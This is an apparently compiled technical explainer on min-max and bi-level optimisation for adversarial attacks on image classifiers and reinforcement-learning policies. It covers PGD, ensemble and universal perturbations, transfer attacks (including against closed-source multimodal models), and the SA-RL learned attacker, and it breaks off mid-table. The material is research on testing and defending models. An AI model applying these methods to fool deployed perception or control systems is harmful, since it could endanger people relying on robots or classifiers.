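# Min-max and bi-level optimisation for adversarial attacks on neural policies

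## Policies, perturbations and nested optimisation problems

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to the network's input that makes its output wrong. The standard example is an image classifier, which can mislabel an image when every pixel is shifted by an amount too small for a person to notice. A neural policy is a network that turns an observation (such as a camera image or a list of joint angles), and sometimes a written instruction, into an action such as a steering angle or a motor command. Neural policies have the same weakness as classifiers, so someone who can alter the observation can change the policy's behaviour without modifying the network.

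The simplest attacks solve one optimisation problem, finding the perturbation that does the most damage within a size limit. Other attacks nest a second problem inside the first. For example, an attacker who wants a single perturbation to fool five networks must also keep working out which network is most resistant, and the answer can change whenever the perturbation does. A nested pair like this is called a bi-level problem. It is also a min-max problem when one level minimises the same quantity that the other maximises.

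### Policies and what an attacker may do to them

Many neural policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the standard model. At each time step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$. The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. The agent draws an action $a_t$ from it, the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent collects a reward $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode,

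$$G=\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two averages build on it: the value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same thing with the first action set to $a$. Strictly speaking, an agent seldom has access to the state. It gets an observation, which may leave things out (a camera does not show what is behind a wall), but attack papers often write $s$ for both.

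The attacker replaces the observation $s$ with a nearby one, $\hat s$, from the set

$$B(s)=\{\hat s : \|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The double bars measure the largest change to any single input value, so $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, caps how far each pixel or sensor reading may move. On the usual image scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 allows each colour value a shift of eight levels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, add the obvious further condition that the result must still be a legal image, with no value off the end of the scale. An attacker who wants the policy to do as badly as possible then faces this problem:

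$$\min_{\hat s_0,\hat s_1,\ldots}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \hat s_t\in B(s_t),\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s_t).$$

Only the policy's input carries a hat. Rewards and transitions still run on the true state.

A policy's action helps determine its next observation, whereas a classifier's label does not affect the next image. A perturbation at step 10 therefore changes the observations available to the attacker from step 11 on. The most damaging perturbation may look harmless when it happens; for example, a walking robot that leans slightly too far loses no reward until it falls. Conversely, forcing a different action achieves little if the two actions have nearly the same $Q$ value. The attacker also has no correct label to push the policy away from. The usual workaround, which the first attacks on reinforcement-learning policies adopted,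 is to treat the policy's action on the clean observation as correct and perturb each observation separately to make that action less likely.

### Single-level attacks: FGSM and PGD

The two standard tools for that job come from image classification. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss, a number that is high when a network with weights $\theta$ does badly at giving input $x$ its label $y$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

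$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_xL$ gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full budget in that direction. If the loss were linear in the input, no attack within the budget could do better. It is not linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

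$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ clips any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the extra steps matter. They trained a large network in three ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and counted the test images it still labelled correctly under a budget of 8 out of 255.

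| Training data | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM-perturbed images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-perturbed images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network in the middle row look almost immune, but a seven-step PGD attack succeeded on every image.

All of these attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. One option is then transfer, where the attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model that it can inspect, in the hope that it also works on the victim. Mądry and colleagues also class transfer attacks as black-box. Their success depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had 50.0%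 accuracy against seven-step PGD on its own gradients and 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy. With a surrogate trained on ordinary images, its accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its accuracy with no attack.

### Upper level and lower level

FGSM and PGD are single-level attacks: they optimise the perturbation against fixed inputs and a fixed objective. The general nested problem has two variables, $u$ and $v$, and two objectives, $F$ and $G$:

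$$\min_{u\in U}\ F\big(u,v^*(u)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^*(u)\in\arg\min_{v\in V}\ G(u,v).$$

It reads most easily from the right. For any given $u$, somebody solves for the $v$ that makes $G$ smallest; call that the response, $v^*(u)$. The choice of $u$ then has to take into account the response it will provoke. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, trace the idea to Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower replies. The min-max problem is the special case $G=-F$. A follower who minimises $-F$ is maximising $F$, so a single objective is left:

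$$\min_{u\in U}\ \max_{v\in V}\ F(u,v).$$

Papers usually call the two levels "inner" and "outer", but the perturbation is the inner variable in some papers and the outer variable in others. Mądry and colleagues study adversarial training, a defence that fits a network's weights to the worst perturbations an attacker can find, so the perturbation is the inner variable and the weights are the outer one. Wang and colleagues look for one perturbation that works on several networks, so the perturbation is the outer variable, and the inner one is a list of numbers that sets how much each network counts. From here on, "upper level" means the problem whose objective depends on the solution of another problem, and "lower level" means the problem that supplies that solution, regardless of which level contains the perturbation.

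### When the response can be ignored

To improve $u$ by gradient steps, the attacker needs to know how $F$ changes with $u$. It changes in two ways: $u$ enters $F$ directly, and $u$ also shifts the response, which enters $F$ as well. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dF}{du}=\nabla_uF(u,v^*)+\Big(\frac{dv^*}{du}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_vF(u,v^*).$$

This full derivative is the hypergradient. Its second term is hard to compute because $v^*$ is the result of an optimisation run and rarely has an explicit formula.

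In a min-max problem the second term drops out. That is the content of Danskin's theorem, a result of 1967. Write $\Phi(u)=\max_vF(u,v)$ for the worst case at $u$. If the lower level has a single maximiser $v^*$, and the attacker has found it exactly, then for a smooth $F$

$$\nabla\Phi(u)=\nabla_uF(u,v^*),$$

with $v^*$ held still. The reason is that a small sidestep from the top of a hill does not change the altitude. The response already maximises $F$, so a slight shift in it leaves $F$ the same to first order; if it sits against the edge of its budget, the same goes for shifts along the edge. An attacker can therefore solve the lower level, freeze the answer, and take an ordinary gradient.

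In practice the attacker rarely finds the exact maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the lower level, because PGD only approximates the maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that people generally stop the lower-level search early, and that a substantially suboptimal solution can give the upper level a misleading direction. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but reported that the worst-case loss still fell during training.

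Ties cause a subtler problem. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that the gradient at *any* one maximiser, if it is not zero, gives a downhill direction for the worst case. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted it with a counterexample. A toy case shows the problem. Let $F=uv$ with $v$ between $-1$ and $1$, so that the worst case is $|u|$. At $u=0$ every $v$ ties. If we pick $v=1$, the downhill direction is to lower $u$, but any step below zero, however small, makes $v=-1$ the maximiser and raises the worst case. It is unclear how much this matters for real networks. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected method that gained robustness faster early in training, but ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with two common components (ReLU units and batch normalisation), and they say that current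 theory cannot explain why.

### When the objectives differ

The hilltop argument no longer holds once $F$ and $G$ are different functions, because $v^*$ is the best point for $G$ and $F$ may have a slope there. Take $G=\tfrac12v^2-uv$, whose minimiser is $v^*=u$. If $F=-G$, the direct term alone gives $u$, which is correct. Now let $F=(v-1)^2$. Since $u$ does not appear in this $F$, the direct term is zero everywhere, and an attacker who relied on it would never change $u$. The hypergradient is $2(u-1)$, which equals $-2$ at $u=0$, so descent increases $u$ towards the solution, $u=1$. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this dependence on the response the "fingerprint" of a bi-level problem.

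There are two usual ways to approximate the missing term. Implicit differentiation starts from the fact that $\nabla_vG=0$ at an unconstrained lower-level solution. Differentiating that condition with respect to $u$ gives, for a single $u$ and $v$,

$$\frac{dv^*}{du}=-\frac{\partial^2G/\partial u\,\partial v}{\partial^2G/\partial v^2},$$

and with many variables the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix, which has one row and one column for every entry of $v$. If $v$ is a perturbation of a colour image 224 pixels square, it has 150,528 entries and the matrix has about 23 billion. Implementers therefore approximate the product without ever building the matrix, or replace the matrix by a multiple of the identity.

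The method's assumptions are a bigger concern than its arithmetic. It needs a unique lower-level solution for each $u$, an assumption that *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (2022) calls "low-level singleton". The formula above also needs an unconstrained lower level, but a perturbation budget is a constraint. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example in which the lower level minimises $(u-v)^2$ over $v$ between ½ and 1. The optimal $v$ stays at ½ until $u$ passes ½ and then rises with $u$, so it has no derivative at $u = ½$.

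Unrolling is the other approximation. The attacker runs $K$ gradient steps on the lower level and differentiates through the whole run. This avoids inverting a matrix, but the usual backward pass has to keep every intermediate step in memory, which is why *From Data to Rewards* (2025) uses implicit differentiation instead. Short runs also understate the response. In the example with $G=\tfrac12v^2-uv$, the true value of $dv^*/du$ is 1; with a step size of 0.1, one unrolled step gives 0.1 and ten steps give 0.65. If the lower-level steps use only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, the estimate is zero, because the sign function is flat almost everywhere. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues list this as a variant of unrolling that needs little computation, but for an attacker whose two objectives really differ, it amounts to ignoring the response.

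Both approximations need access to the lower-level objective or to the procedure that solves it. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, avoid needing either by perturbing one upper-level coordinate at a time and measuring how the lower-level solution changes. This requires a new lower-level solution for each coordinate, so a single update of the image above would take 150,528 of them.

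The 2021 paper on fast adversarial training gives some idea of how much the extra term helps, though for a defence rather than an attack. Its bi-level method classified 48.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 45.5% for the standard fast method. Each pass through the data took 61 seconds instead of 23. The bi-level method also replaced the signed lower-level step with a smooth one, so the gain cannot be attributed to the hypergradient alone.

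### Alternating updates and the order of play

Solving the lower level afresh for every upper-level step takes a lot of computation. The common shortcut is to alternate, taking a step on $u$, then one or a few steps on $v$, and repeating. For min-max problems this is gradient descent-ascent, and it can fail on very simple functions. With $F=uv$ the solution is the origin, but updating both variables at once with step size $\eta$ multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $1+\eta^2$ each round, so the iterates spiral outwards. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training of a linear classifier may never converge, even when each side plays its exact best reply in turn.

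*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) shows that gradient descent ascent finds a stationary point of the worst case $\Phi$ if $F$ is concave in $v$, and so has no separate peaks in $v$, and the two levels use suitably different step sizes. That stationary point need not be the global optimum.

When both levels run through a neural network, concavity usually fails as well, and the results for the general case are negative. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding even a local min-max point is PPAD-hard when the only constraint keeps each variable within its own interval, as an $\varepsilon$-budget does for each pixel. PPAD is a class of problems, including finding Nash equilibria, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Plain gradient descent avoids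 this difficulty because the loss falls as it runs, whereas descent-ascent has no such decreasing quantity, which is consistent with its tendency to cycle. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) counts how often an algorithm must evaluate the function and concludes that no efficient method of the gradient-descent type exists for the general case.

The order of play also matters. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) use the function $\sin(u+v)$, where $u$ minimises, $v$ maximises, and at every point at least one player can gain by moving. If $u$ moves first, $v can always make the value 1, whereas if $v$ moves first, $u$ can always make it $-1$. For a robot that takes instructions, the order determines whether the attacker must fix one image before knowing the instruction or can tailor an image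 to each instruction. The first task is never easier than the second, and a solver that treats both levels symmetrically can fail to distinguish between them.

These are worst-case theorems, and an attacker does not need the optimum. A perturbation that makes a robot drop a cup succeeds even if a worse one exists. The missing guarantee is a problem for the defender, because a failed attack does not show that the policy is robust. There is some reassuring evidence for single-level attacks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But they kept the network fixed, so the result is not evidence about problems where both levels change together.

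## One perturbation against many targets: the min-max attack on image classifiers

Until 2019, researchers used min-max optimisation mostly for defence, in adversarial training. In *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (the final title of their *Unified Min-Max Framework*), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used it to attack several targets with one perturbation. The targets can be images as well as networks. Their attack minimises the loss on the most resistant target, because the usual approach of running PGD on the average loss can leave one target almost unaffected even when the average falls a long way. Later attacks on policies reuse this worst-case idea. One of them, FreezeVLA, looks for a single image that stops a robot under any instruction, but it searches over instructions instead of adjusting weights on the targets.

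### The objective and the algorithm

Let $F_i(\delta)$ be the attack loss on target $i$, a number that is low when the perturbation $\delta$ fools that target. With $K$ targets, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal X}\ \max_{w\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iF_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w-\frac{\mathbf 1}{K}\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The set $\mathcal X$ contains the perturbations within the budget, and $\mathcal P$ is the probability simplex, the set of lists of $K$ non-negative weights that add up to 1.

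Without the last term, the best response is to put all the weight on the target with the highest loss. If two targets were similarly difficult, all the weight would keep switching between them, making the search unstable. The $\gamma$ term penalises uneven weights. At $\gamma=0$ the attack is purely worst-case, and as $\gamma$ grows the weights approach $1/K$ and the attack approaches plain averaging.

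Wang and colleagues put this objective to three uses, which differ only in what $F_i$ measures:

- **Several models.** $F_i$ is the loss of network $i$ on one image.
- **Several images.** $F_i$ is the loss of one network on image $i$, so the result is a universal perturbation for that group of images.
- **Several transformations.** $F_i$ is the average loss over random transformations of type $i$, such as rotations or lighting changes. With equal weights this is expectation over transformation (EOT), a standard way to build attacks on physical objects.

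The algorithm alternates between two steps, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes and $\Pi$ is a projection back into the allowed set:

1. Hold the weights and take one PGD step on the weighted loss: $\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal X}\big(\delta-\alpha\sum_iw_i\nabla F_i(\delta)\big)$.
2. Hold the new perturbation and move the weights uphill: $w\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal P}\big(w+\beta\,[F(\delta)-\gamma(w-\mathbf 1/K)]\big)$, where $F(\delta)$ is the list of all $K$ losses.

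The second step shifts weight towards the targets with the highest losses. Its projection subtracts the same number from every weight and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the weights add up to 1. The lower level, which sets the weights, has only $K$ variables, and the whole attack took 1.31 times as long as PGD on the average loss.

The penalty also makes the best weights unique for each perturbation, as Danskin's theorem requires. Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. The proof assumes that the losses are smooth, which is not true of networks with ReLU units. It also assumes that the set of perturbations is convex, which is not true when the number of changed pixels is capped, a constraint Wang and colleagues also tested.

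### A two-target example

Suppose an attack on two targets has losses $1-\delta$ and $1+0.5\delta$, where $\delta$ is a single number between $-1$ and $1$ and a lower loss means a stronger attack. Raising $\delta$ lowers the first loss and raises the second at half the rate. The average loss is $1-0.25\delta$, so minimising it gives $\delta=1$, with losses of 0 and 1.5. Min-max instead minimises the higher of the two losses, which gives $\delta=0$, where both equal 1.

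Which choice is better depends on how low a loss has to be before the attack counts as successful:

| Highest loss that counts as success | Averaging (losses 0 and 1.5) | Min-max (losses 1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to just under 1 | Fools the first target | Fools neither |
| From 1 to just under 1.5 | Fools the first target | Fools both |
| 1.5 or more | Fools both | Fools both |

More generally, if any perturbation brings every loss below the threshold, the exact min-max solution does too, because no other perturbation has a lower maximum loss. If no such perturbation exists, min-max may use the budget on a target it cannot fool and miss others that averaging would have fooled.

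The penalty moves the solution between these two extremes. Here the solution is $\delta=2\gamma/9$ until $\gamma$ reaches 4.5, and from there on it coincides with averaging. Up to that point the weights settle at 1/3 and 2/3, the only values at which the two slopes cancel. The method works only if the weights react to the perturbation, because fixing them at 1/3 and 2/3 from the start would make the weighted loss exactly 1 for every $\delta$, leaving the attacker no basis for choosing one.

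The example also shows the cause of the instability at $\gamma=0$. The objective is then $1-1.5\,(w_1-\tfrac13)\,\delta$, which is the earlier function $uv$ shifted and rescaled, so alternating steps circle the solution without reaching it.

### Results against averaging

To test the attack on several models, Wang and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and four on CIFAR-10. They counted the images on which a single perturbation fooled all four classifiers for a dataset. The attack loss was the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score, and it kept falling until the wrong label led by 50. An attack that minimises the average loss can therefore lower it by pushing an already fooled network further into error.

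The MNIST results, with a budget of 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, are consistent with that. Under averaging, two networks classified about 1% or less of the perturbed images correctly, while the other two classified 41% and 35% correctly. Min-max cut those two higher figures to 7% and 6%, and accuracy on the two easily fooled networks rose only to 2.5% and 0.4%. The next table compares other ways of setting the weights (the CIFAR-10 budget was 0.05).

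| Weights | All four fooled, MNIST | All four fooled, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Equal, with each network's loss clipped | 71.5% | 77.8% |
| Set by hand, higher for more robust networks | 74.3% | 73.5% |
| Fixed at min-max's average final weights | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Min-max | 90.2% | 84.4% |

Good fixed weights account for about 30 of the 42 points gained on MNIST and 8 of the 11 on CIFAR-10, but an attacker would have to run min-max first to find them. The remaining points may not all come from changing the weights during the attack, because min-max also finds separate weights for each image, whereas the fixed weights are averaged over images.

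For universal perturbations, Wang and colleagues divided 10,000 test images into random groups and built one perturbation per group. With pairs of images the two methods were close. With groups of five, min-max raised the share of fully fooled CIFAR-10 groups from 40.2% to 55.7% on one network and from 19.6% to 33.7% on another. Groups of ten show the trade-off from the two-target example:

| Network, groups of ten CIFAR-10 images | Images fooled: averaging → min-max | Groups fully fooled: averaging → min-max |
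|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | 71.2% → 65.6% | 4.5% → 11.8% |
| LeNetV2 | 72.0% → 82.9% | 8.9% → 25.1% |
| VGG16 | 85.9% → 79.1% | 22.4% → 30.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.0% → 45.5% | 0.4% → 2.4% |

On three of the four networks, min-max fooled every image in more groups than averaging did, but it fooled fewer images overall. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible would do better with averaging on those networks. Wang and colleagues report relative gains, so they list GoogLeNet's rise from 0.4% to 2.4% as a 600% lift.

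The gains were smaller for transformations. The perturbation had to work on the original image and on five transformed versions of it: two kinds of flip, a brightness change, gamma correction and cropping. Min-max beat EOT by 4 to 7 percentage points on the share of images for which the attack succeeded in all six versions. In the earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also give the average success rate for this test, which rose by about 1 point.

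The paper suggests reading the final weights as a measure of how hard each target is to attack. The weights rank the targets fairly well but exaggerate the differences in difficulty. In one group of five digits, two images needed almost the same budget when attacked alone (0.176 and 0.171), yet their weights were 0.85 and 0.15.

### Working without gradients

All of these attacks need the gradients of every target. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, replace them with estimates from queries. Their method, ZO-Min-Max (ZO stands for zeroth-order, meaning that it uses only function values), tries $q$ random directions $u_j$ of length 1 and measures how much a small step $\mu$ along each one changes the loss:

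$$\widehat\nabla F(\delta)=\frac{d}{q\mu}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[F(\delta+\mu u_j)-F(\delta)\big]\,u_j ,$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. The weight step needs no estimate, because its gradient consists of the losses themselves, which the attacker can observe.

The proven error bound has the form $1/T+1/b+d/q$, where $b$ is the number of samples per step. Increasing the number of iterations $T$ shrinks only the first term. Since $d$ is in the hundreds of thousands for a typical photograph and the experiment used only $q=10$ directions, the bound offers little assurance in practice. The experiment was small, with two ImageNet classifiers and two classes of 20 images each. ZO-Min-Max ended with slightly higher attack losses than the version that used true gradients.

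Liu, Lu and colleagues also tried solving for the best weights exactly at every step. This variant did better at first, but the alternating version had almost caught up by the end. For a problem this simple, a formula can therefore replace the second level, leaving an ordinary single-level attack.

### From known targets to unseen ones

Wang and colleagues' attacker knows every network in the set, whereas a transfer attack uses a set of surrogates to fool a network outside it. The most resistant surrogate is not necessarily the best guide to that network, so recent transfer attacks often set the weights by other rules. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses the agreement and disagreement among the surrogates' gradients, and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks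 against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses changes in a similarity score from one evaluation to the next. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) keeps a min-max problem but averages over the surrogates. Its lower level chooses a second small perturbation to undo as much of the attack as possible, so the attacker has to find a region where the attack works throughout.

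Another option is to change the surrogate itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, do this in a method called DM-UAP. It looks for one perturbation that works on all images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+\delta),y_i\big),\qquad(\theta_i^*,x_i^*)\in\arg\min_{\theta',\,x'}L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),y_i\big).$$

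The lower level searches near the surrogate's original weights $\theta$ and near each image $x_i$ for the weights and image that together give the most confident classification. The perturbation then has to overcome that confidence. Despite the name "maximin", $\delta$ does not appear in the lower-level problem, so the response does not depend on $\delta$ and the second term of the hypergradient is zero. The lower level effectively produces harder training material. An attacker could prepare this in advance, but storing a separate network for every image would take too much memory. Before each update of $\delta$, DM-UAP therefore prepares one altered network per batch of 125 images, taking ten steps on the weights and then ten on the images. The search ranges widen over 20 passes through the data.

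Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested DM-UAP on ImageNet with a budget of 10/255, building perturbations on each of five networks in turn and applying them to all five. With only 500 training images, DM-UAP changed the predicted label on 66.0% of test images on average, about 12 points more than SGA, the method they treat as the state of the art. AT-UAP, which alters the images but not the network, came closest at 56.3%. With 10,000 training images, the lead over SGA shrank to under 3 points. On one network, DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes, compared with 1 hour 29 minutes for SGA and 28 minutes for plain averaging. The order of the steps also mattered, as alternating single steps on the weights and the images did worse than skipping the lower level altogether.

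Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, put a min-max problem inside a bi-level one. Their method, BMAT, learns a better starting perturbation for PGD, which usually starts from zero or random noise. In each round, BMAT runs a few steps from the current start, updating the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss and the surrogate's weights to lower it. It then tests the resulting perturbation on a second network and adjusts the start accordingly. After a few rounds, ordinary PGD runs from the learned start.

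The upper-level loss comes from a different network, so the two objectives differ, and BMAT estimates the hypergradient by implicit differentiation. However, the starting point is not a variable in the lower-level objective and matters only because the search stops early, so the implicit formula, taken literally, would give a gradient of zero. BMAT's experiments therefore support it more than its derivation does.

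Those experiments used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten other ImageNet classifiers as victims. With 40 backward passes (gradient computations through the network) per attack, BMAT succeeded 15.0% of the time and PGD 8.0%. An earlier bi-level attack, BETAK, reached 12.1% but used almost three times as much memory as BMAT. PGD did no better with 40 passes than with 10, so BMAT's advantage does not come from computation alone. BMAT also had the benefit of a second network, Inception-v3. In a separate test without that network, BMAT raised the success rate of a stronger single-level attack from 39.5% to 46.5%, but took more than four times as long (1.49 seconds instead of 0.35).

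Liu, Guo and Gao also measured how much each of the method's two parts contributed on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Against convolutional networks, the learned start brought nearly all of the improvement, and adapting the surrogate's weights as well made the attack slightly weaker. Against transformers, the adaptation helped. On one of the two transformer victims, the learned start alone did worse than the baseline attack, and BMAT beat the baseline only with the adaptation.

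## SA-RL: an attacker trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can gain from planning ahead against a policy, unlike against an image classifier, because each perturbation also affects later observations. One way to plan is to train a second policy that chooses the perturbations. The best-known method of this kind is SA-RL, where SA stands for "state-adversarial". Unlike PGD, it plans over time. SA-RL has only one optimiser while the victim's weights stay fixed, but the problem gains a second level when the victim also learns.

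### The attacker's decision problem

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The extended version, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), adds an attacker $\nu$ that shows the agent a state $\nu(s)$ from the allowed set $B(s)$ in place of the true state $s$. As before, the attacker changes only the observation. If it shifts a car's GPS reading, the car itself stays where it was.

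In much other work on robust reinforcement learning, the adversary acts on the physical system instead of the agent's observations. In *Taming the Adversary* (2026), for example, the adversary applies an external force to the machine, which changes the true state but leaves the observation accurate.

Now hold the victim fixed. To the attacker, the victim is then just another part of the world, and the attacker faces an ordinary MDP of its own. Its state is the true state $s$. Its action is the false observation $\hat s$, and the next state follows from whatever the victim does in response:

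$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. (The formal definition averages over the victim's possible actions and adds a large penalty for any $\hat s$ outside $B(s)$.)

This equivalence means that standard results about MDPs carry over. A strongest attacker exists, it needs no randomness, and it can choose its perturbation from the current state alone. The victim's value under that attacker satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

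$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can solve this equation by starting from a guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

### A three-state example

Suppose a robot on a narrow walkway is in one of three states: facing along the walkway, facing the edge, or fallen. It can step, turn or stand still, and a turn switches it between the two directions. Each turn, and each step along the walkway, earns 1 point. Standing still earns 0.8. A step over the edge earns nothing, and neither does anything after it. The victim's policy steps when it sees the walkway ahead, turns when it sees the edge, and stands still if the robot appears to have fallen. With a discount factor of 0.9, an undisturbed robot earns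 $1+0.9+0.81+\ldots=10$.

If the attacker can make any state look like any other, it has three options while the robot faces along the walkway:

| What the robot sees | What it does | Reward now | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the best attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walkway | Steps | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| A fall | Stands still | 0.8 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| The edge | Turns | 1 | 10 | 1 |

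An attacker who minimises the immediate reward shows the robot a fall, so the robot stands still at every step and its return drops from 10 to 8. An attacker who uses the victim's ordinary $Q$ values makes the same choice, because those values are calculated as if nobody interferes afterwards, and an undisturbed robot facing the edge turns back. Under the usual PGD objective, which is to make the clean action less likely, a fall and the edge score equally, since either one stops the robot from stepping.

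In the planned attack, the attacker first shows the robot the edge. The robot turns towards the real edge and loses no reward. The attacker then shows it the walkway, and the robot steps off with a total return of 1.

Two passes of the Bellman equation are enough to find this plan. All values start at zero, so the first pass compares only immediate rewards, and standing still comes out best. That pass also gives a value of zero to the state where the robot faces the edge, and with this value in the second pass, turning comes out best.

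In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) sort earlier attacks into four types, including those that make the best action less likely and those that make the worst action more likely. They use small MDPs to prove that each type can miss the strongest attacker.

The attack can also work on a victim that is not a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid with a target and several traps and computed the exact optimal policy without a network. An attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell made it run into a trap repeatedly. The policy was optimal for accurate observations, and a smoother network would not have fixed this weakness.

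### SA-RL on simulated robots

The Bellman equation is impractical for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings and unknown dynamics. The 2021 paper therefore trains a neural network as the attacker, a method its authors call the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because a trained network is only approximately optimal. Sun and colleagues gave it the name SA-RL. Training repeats four steps:

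1. The attacker network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$.
2. The program adds $\Delta$ to $s$ and clips the result to the budget, which gives $\hat s$.
3. The victim acts on $\hat s$, and the simulator returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
4. The program records $(s,\Delta,-r,s')$ and, after a batch of such records, updates the attacker by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy.

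The attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients or weights, but it must run the victim for many episodes and know the true states and rewards. This is easy in a simulator and much harder with someone else's robot.

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on four walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where each observation consists of 11 to 111 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The victims were policies trained with PPO. Two of the rival attacks come from the 2020 paper and correspond to short-sighted choices in the walkway example. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the perturbation that changes the victim's action distribution the most. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack first learns the victim's $Q$ values, then pushes the victim towards actions with low $Q$ values. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

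| Task (budget) | No attack | Random noise | MAD | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
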